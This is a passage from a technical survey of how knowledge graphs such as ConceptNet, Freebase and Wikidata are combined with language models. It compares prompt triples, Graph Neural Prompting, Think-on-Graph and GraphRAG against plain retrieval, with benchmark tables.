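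However, Marcus and Lenat asked for reliability, which a high average does not guarantee. In the BrainBench results, the best model got some questions right in one run and wrong in another. An inference engine with the same facts and rules would give the same answer each time, including the same wrong answer if a rule were wrong.

Scale has helped least with tracing how a model reached an answer and correcting what it has learned. A model's written reasoning may not be the reason for its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* acknowledges that on multiple-choice questions, which include all its commonsense datasets, a model can easily reach the right option through wrong steps. A developer who finds a false belief in a model has no entry to correct, whereas a ConceptNet maintainer does.

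The ConceptNet systems never tested Lenat and Marcus's own remedy, formal rules and strict deduction, so these results don't show that it would work better on common sense. The systems used simple triples and a neural network. The best support for the remedy comes from problems with a clear logical form. On these, *To CoT or not to CoT?* found that models working step by step did worse than a symbolic solver, a program that computes the answer by exact rules. But a solver needs the problem in formal notation. For the rental car, someone would first have to write down that returning a thing means bringing it back, along with countless similar rules.

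## Knowledge graphs attached to large language models (2023 to 2026)

Researchers could build a graph network into RoBERTa because they could train the two together. Many of the largest models since 2023 are available only as online services, and retraining even the open ones is expensive. Researchers therefore usually connect the graph without retraining the model. They write triples into the prompt, train a small graph network whose output is fed to the model as an extra token, or have the model search the graph one edge at a time.

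### Triples in the prompt

Adding triples to a prompt takes no training, whereas the developers of DEKCOR and KEAR fine-tuned language models on questions with retrieved facts. In *Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a program turned 3.4 million ConceptNet triples into sentences and found the one whose vector was closest to the question's. It then put that sentence before the question in a prompt to Llama 2-Chat, which Meta released in 2023. In the paper's example, the question concept is "liquor", the closest node is "alcohol", and the chosen sentence is that alcohol causes sleep.

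### Graph Neural Prompting

Tian, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Prompting with Large Language Models*, trained a network to condense part of ConceptNet into a single vector, which the language model then processes like a word. The method has five steps:

1. A program matches the question and the answer options to concepts in the graph and retrieves everything within two edges of them.
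2. A graph attention network passes messages over this subgraph and produces a vector for every concept.
3. An attention step relates each concept to the words of the question and the options.
4. The program averages the concept vectors into one.
5. A small network converts this average to the length of the language model's word vectors, and the program places the result in front of the question.

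The attention in step 3 follows this formula:

H′ = softmax( H Tᵀ / √d ) T

Each row of H is the vector of one concept, and each row of T is the vector of one word in the text, both with d numbers. The softmax step turns the comparisons into attention weights that add up to 1, as in QA-GNN. If the concept "family" gets a weight of 0.8 on the word "genealogy" and 0.2 on "babies", its new vector is 0.8 times the vector for "genealogy" plus 0.2 times the vector for "babies".

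Every row of H′ is therefore an average of words already in the question or the options, and the graph only sets the weights. If the formula is complete, ConceptNet can direct the model towards an option that it links to the question, but it can't introduce a concept that the text doesn't mention. One published example fits this reading. For a question about the best way to guess a baby's eye colour, the subgraph linked "babies" to "family", "record" and "genealogy", which all appear in the right option. A version without the graph picked the option of taking a random guess.

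During training, the program also hides some of the subgraph's edges and rewards the graph network for scoring them above random ones. The language model can stay frozen, so that only the graph network learns, or it can train a little through LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model, much as adapters do.

*The Graph Language* (Pirrò, 2026) extends this approach to questions without answer options, which Graph Neural Prompting can't handle. The frozen language model receives one vector for the whole subgraph and one for each of the most relevant nodes. A small classifier then uses the model's output to pick one of the graph's nodes as the answer.

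### Think-on-Graph: choosing edges step by step

Both methods retrieve facts once, before the language model starts on the question. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Think-on-Graph*, let the model steer the search instead. One of their examples concerns the majority party in the country where Canberra is. The graph has no "majority party" edge for Australia, so a program that translates the question into a single database query finds nothing. Think-on-Graph proceeds as follows:

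1. The model picks out the starting point, "Canberra".
2. A program lists every relation attached to Canberra, and the model keeps the three that look most useful: "capital of", "country" and "territory".
3. The program looks up where these edges lead. Two lead to Australia and one to the Australian Capital Territory. If an edge type led to many places, the model would choose among them too.
4. The model judges whether the paths found so far are enough to answer the question. They aren't, so the search continues from the new nodes.
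5. In the second round, a "prime minister" edge leads from Australia to Anthony Albanese, and the model judges that this is enough.
6. The model adds from its own memory that Albanese belongs to the Labor Party, and gives that as the answer.

The answer combines two edges from the graph with one fact from the model's weights. If the search has not found enough information after a set number of rounds, the model answers from its weights alone.

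A person can read the path and correct an outdated entry in it, as Sun and colleagues show with a baseball stadium that the graph listed under an old name. The method needs many more calls to the language model, at most 2ND + D + 1 per question for N paths and D rounds, or 22 with the usual three paths and three rounds. Using a simple word-matching formula to choose the edges reduced this to four calls, but accuracy on one set of questions fell from 58.8% to 51.4%.

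### The same model with and without ConceptNet

Researchers have to run the same model with and without a graph to measure what it adds. *Open-ended Commonsense Reasoning with Unrestricted Answer Scope* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) removed the options from CommonsenseQA and had people judge the answers. Without options, a model can no longer use a missing ConceptNet edge to rule out an invented one. The paper's program starts from the concepts in the question and follows ConceptNet's edges outwards. At each step, RoBERTa-large scores a sentence that combines the question, a candidate answer and the path as the reason. For a question about what people aim to do at work, the path runs from "people" through "office" to "finish jobs".

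With ConceptNet, RoBERTa-large answered 38.5% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly, compared with 27.5% when it filled in a blank by itself. On QASC, a set of school-science questions, its score rose from 29.4% to 46.7%. Some of these large gains probably come from the form of the answers. ConceptNet contains phrases, many of which the workers who wrote CommonsenseQA used as correct answers, whereas filling in a blank favours single words. Training on paths that led to the correct answers in the training questions raised the CommonsenseQA score to 52.3%. GPT-3 scored 47.6% with neither the graph nor the training.

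*Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) tested a 2026 model with 0.8 billion weights on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other. The study gave the model graphs made from the two sentences, with or without a subgraph from ConceptNet, and adding the subgraph made no difference.

| Model | Weights | Test | Method | Without ConceptNet | With ConceptNet |
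|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | CommonsenseQA, no options | search for an answer in the graph | 27.5% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8 billion | SNLI | added subgraph | 89.5% | 89.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 3 billion | OpenBookQA | triples in the prompt | 69.2% | 58.8% to 62.8% |
| FLAN-T5 | 11 billion | OpenBookQA | triples in the prompt | 76.8% | 60.0% to 72.8% |
| FLAN-T5 with LoRA | 3 billion | OpenBookQA | Graph Neural Prompting | 80.4% | 83.4% |
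| FLAN-T5 with LoRA | 11 billion | OpenBookQA | Graph Neural Prompting | 88.6% | 89.6% |
| Llama 2-Chat | 7 to 70 billion | CommonsenseQA | one triple in the prompt | 56.8% | 58.6% |

Tian and colleagues' FLAN-T5 rows allow the best comparison by size because the two models differ in little else. Graph Neural Prompting added 3.0 points to the smaller model on OpenBookQA and 1.0 to the larger. Averaged over OpenBookQA and three other commonsense tests, the gains were 1.8 and 0.8 points. KEAR's triples had likewise helped stronger models less. But on a test of 500 questions, a gain of one point is five answers, and Tian and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between runs. By contrast, on two medical tests with a medical graph, the smaller model gained nothing and the larger one gained 2.0 and 3.3 points.

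With a frozen language model, the gains are much bigger and don't shrink as the model gets larger. Graph Neural Prompting beat prompt tuning, which learns one set of extra vectors for a whole benchmark, by 7.6 points on OpenBookQA with the smaller model and by 8.4 with the larger. This is weak evidence that the graph's facts help, because the graph network also has more weights with which to learn the task. On the medical test BioASQ, the smaller model scored 66.7% with prompt tuning, 89.4% with the graph network, and 92.7% with LoRA, whether or not the graph was added. Most of the frozen model's gain on this test must therefore have come from learning the task.

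Tian and colleagues did not shuffle or corrupt the graph to check whether its content mattered, but one of their experiments bears on the question. When they replaced the graph network with one that processes the names of the relations, accuracy on OpenBookQA fell slightly, from 79.8% to 79.0% for the smaller model and from 87.2% to 85.2% for the larger. As with QA-GNN and the edge counter, most of the useful information seems to lie in which concepts are connected.

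None of these comparisons with ConceptNet includes a large model from 2025 or 2026. Small open models without a graph now score about as well as people on CommonsenseQA, so a graph has little room to improve results on that benchmark.

### Why added triples can lower accuracy

Every method that added ConceptNet triples to FLAN-T5's prompt lowered its OpenBookQA score, by 4 to nearly 17 points. Tian and colleagues attribute the drop to irrelevant facts. For example, the subgraph for a question about eye colour also contained "round" and "nursery".

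The study of Llama 2-Chat tested irrelevant facts directly, which few studies of this period did. All of its scores are for the 1,221 development questions of CommonsenseQA:

| Text before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 56.8% |
| one relevant triple | 58.6% |
| one irrelevant triple | 53.6% |
| three unconnected irrelevant triples | 54.0% |
| three irrelevant triples in a chain | 56.7% to 57.6% |
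| one relevant triple and a chain of two | 59.8% |
| one Wikipedia passage | 54.6% |

Adding an irrelevant triple to the prompt reduced the number of correct answers by 40, while adding a relevant one increased it by 22, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy fell to 54.6% when the relevant triple came after the question. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, found that random facts worked as well as matching ones during fine-tuning. A likely reason for the difference is that fine-tuning can teach a model to ignore useless text, and prompting alone does not provide this training.

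The paper interprets its results with irrelevant chains as evidence that connected facts help a model reason, whatever the facts are about. But the best version of these chains produced only nine more correct answers out of 1,221 than the question alone, and other versions produced fewer. A simpler reading is that connected sentences distract the model less than unconnected ones.

The same facts can also help or harm a model's answers depending on their format. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes a CommonsenseQA question that GPT-3.5 answered correctly when given the facts as sentences, but not when given them as bare triples or as a description of the graph.

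Even relevant facts may be redundant if the model already knows them. According to *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver* (2023), ChatGPT stated the knowledge behind commonsense questions accurately 82.7% of the time on average. On most of the benchmarks, these statements were about as accurate for the questions it got wrong as for those it got right, so its errors there came largely from how it applied the facts. A triple that repeats a fact doesn't correct such errors.

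A model may also fail to use a graph that it does receive. In *The Mystery of Compositional Generalization in Graph-based Generative Commonsense Reasoning*, Fu and Frank (2024) gave models a few ConceptNet concepts with the edges between them and had them write a sentence containing the concepts. For example, a model given "oven", "pizza" and "cheese" might write that someone puts a cheese pizza in an oven. Mistral 7B included 69.9% of the concepts when the examples in the prompt used the same combination of relations as the test, but only 59.9% when the examples covered each relation but never that combination. Fu and Frank did not run the models without the graph, so the results don't establish whether the edges helped.

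### Right facts, wrong facts and no facts

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) has the most thorough controls of this period. It tests six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 125 questions about facts in Wikidata. For each question, a program built a set of 50 triples around the answer path, the triples needed to reach the answer. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

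| What the prompt contained | "Use only these facts" | Own knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|
| the right triples | 57.9 | 62.7 |
| another question's triples | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| no triples | 3.5 | 29.9 |

When the models could also use their own knowledge, the right triples doubled the score. Triples from another question lowered it by 6.8 points compared with no triples, so wrong facts seem to have kept the models from using some of their correct knowledge. However, the run without triples used a slightly different instruction, which may account for part of the difference. The effect also varied between models. With the wrong triples, GPT-5 rose from 33.4 to 38.7, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 2.7.

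Irrelevant triples did no harm when the right ones were also present. Canedo kept the answer path and replaced all the other triples, about half of the 50, with triples from an unrelated question, and the average score changed by 0.3 points. The triples that hurt FLAN-T5 were not guaranteed to contain what the question needed, which may explain the difference. Commonsense questions often have no single answer path for a program to retrieve. The newer models may also be better at ignoring irrelevant triples.

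Canedo's paper also retracts an earlier finding that graphs hurt on questions that need three or four steps. In that first analysis, the models with a graph were told to answer only from the supplied facts, while the models without one could answer from memory. When both got the strict instruction, the graph helped on questions of up to three steps, and the result for four steps was inconclusive. When the models could use their own knowledge, the graph lowered the score on the 12 four-step questions from 54.5 to 42.5, but the supplied triples contained the answer to only four of them.

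### Facts that a model lacks

Graphs such as Freebase and Wikidata hold many specific facts that even a large model may have seen only a few times, unlike most of the everyday facts in ConceptNet. With these graphs, the gain did not shrink as models grew. Sun and colleagues compared models using Think-on-Graph with the same models reasoning step by step on their own. They used two sets of questions about facts in Freebase, and those in ComplexWebQuestions need longer chains.

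| Model | ComplexWebQuestions, alone | With the graph | WebQSP, alone | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 39.1% | 57.6% | 57.4% | 68.9% |
| ChatGPT | 38.8% | 58.9% | 62.2% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4 | 46.0% | 69.5% | 67.3% | 82.6% |

The gain on ComplexWebQuestions rose from 18.5 points for Llama 2 to 23.5 for GPT-4. Stronger models are probably better at choosing edges, and none of the three had memorised most of the facts. The smallest model with the graph also beat GPT-4 without it, a result the KEAR team had hoped to establish for common sense.

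These benchmarks favour Freebase because their questions were written from it, just as CommonsenseQA favours ConceptNet. When Sun and colleagues replaced Freebase with Wikidata, ChatGPT's gain on ComplexWebQuestions fell from 21.2 points to 17.3, which is still large for a graph that the question writers did not use. Sun and colleagues did not test a corrupted graph.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, separated the effect of new facts from the effect of the method. GPT-4.1 wrote a database query for each question, a program ran the query on a medical graph, and the answering model received the results. The researchers first tested this procedure on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, using a public medical graph. They then tested it on questions written from a graph of invented drugs and diseases.

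| Answering model | MedQA, alone | With the public graph | Invented facts, alone | With the invented graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3% | 72.7% | 23.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7% | 82.0% | 22.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 23.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 92.0% | 21.3% | 100% |

The public graph made no measurable difference to any of the four models' scores, although 82% of the queries returned results. With the invented facts, every model went from guessing among four options to near-perfect accuracy. These questions were easy once the model had the right entry, so the gain of more than 75 points shows how much having the fact helped. Real medical questions would need more than a lookup.

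Their pilot study is a reason to be cautious about the claim that graphs help weak models and hurt strong ones. With eight questions, the effect of the graph fell steadily from a gain of 25 points for the weakest model to a loss of 12.5 points for the strongest, but this pattern disappeared with 200 questions.

Language models can guess some facts that are newer than their training data. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested language models on 13 drugs that American regulators approved in 2026, after most of the models had been trained. Without a graph, the models matched about 84% of the drugs to the right disease, mostly because drug names follow conventions. For instance, a name ending in "-penem" indicates an antibiotic. The models reliably failed on one drug whose name gave no hint, and the graph supplied the answer.

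Larger models also rely more on memorized knowledge when they have a graph. *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025) compared five models that answered each question from a graph built for it. DeepSeek-V3, the strongest, had the largest gap between its accuracy and the share of needed information in the graph. On multi-step questions, its accuracy exceeded that share, so some of its correct answers must have come from its weights.

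### Graph retrieval against plain text retrieval

When a model lacks the facts, retrieved text can supply them instead of a knowledge graph. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) splits documents into passages, finds those most similar to a question and puts them in the prompt. It can use a company's internal documents or a hospital's guidelines without converting them to triples. Graph-based versions, often called GraphRAG, first have a language model extract a knowledge graph from the same documents.

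*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods under the same conditions, with Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) answering the questions. Natural Questions mostly requires finding one fact, while HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG require combining several. The scores are F1 for Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and accuracy for MultiHop-RAG.

| What the model received | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MultiHop-RAG |
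|---|---|---|---|
| text passages (plain RAG) | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 |
| triples and their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, details about the entities | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, summaries of whole topics | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 |
| text passages found through a graph (HippoRAG2) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 |

Triples alone did far worse than plain text on all three question sets, partly because extraction loses information. Only about two-thirds of the answers to Natural Questions and HotpotQA appeared in the extracted graphs. HippoRAG2, which did best on the questions with several steps, uses the graph only to find passages, and the model then reads the original text. It gained about three points on each of the multi-step sets and lost nearly four on Natural Questions. This is evidence that links between documents help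 search, but not that triples are a good way to give facts to a model.

The outcome also depends on the type of question. On MultiHop-RAG questions about the order of events, plain RAG scored 30.7% and Microsoft's topic summaries scored 53.3%. On questions that the documents don't answer, where the model should say it lacks the information, plain RAG scored 96.0% and the topic summaries scored 19.3%.

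The connections in an extracted graph depend on merging different names for the same thing. *Less is More* (2025) shows that without this step, graph retrieval does no better than plain retrieval, because both find the same separate facts. In ConceptNet, Synonym edges link these names. The paper also notes that triples extracted by a language model contain errors, and it uses another model to score each triple and remove the doubtful ones.

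Graphs also take more tokens and time. *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* (2025) found that extracting a knowledge graph used the most tokens of any way of organising documents, and that keeping the original passages was crucial for specific questions. In *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025), Microsoft's GraphRAG used the most tokens and time per question, and plain RAG used the fewest tokens. In *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025), Xiang, Wu and colleagues cite a comparison in which graph retrieval improved reasoning on HotpotQA by 4.5% but took 2.3 times as long.

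A graph can save money when people ask about the same facts repeatedly. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru hid 40 invented facts in documents and asked two questions about each. Plain text in the prompt and a graph extracted from the documents both gave 100% accuracy. The text method called a language model for all 80 questions, while the graph method made 40 calls, one to extract each fact, and answered the remaining questions by direct lookup.

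### Facts and symbolic tools

Language models also work with symbolic programs, such as an interpreter that runs the code they write or a proof checker that tests each step of a mathematical argument. These programs don't supply facts about the world. An interpreter can work out that milk bought on 3 May expires on 12 May if it lasts nine days, but the model has to supply the nine days. A proof checker can reject an invalid step, but it doesn't contain everyday facts either. The success of these programs therefore supports Lenat and Marcus's argument that exact rules make inference reliable, but it isn't evidence that a store of everyday facts improves a language model. A database query uses exact rules to look up stored facts, and Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's experiments help to separate the effects of the two. The same query method made no difference on the public medical graph and raised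 accuracy by more than 75 points on the invented one, so the gain came from the new facts.
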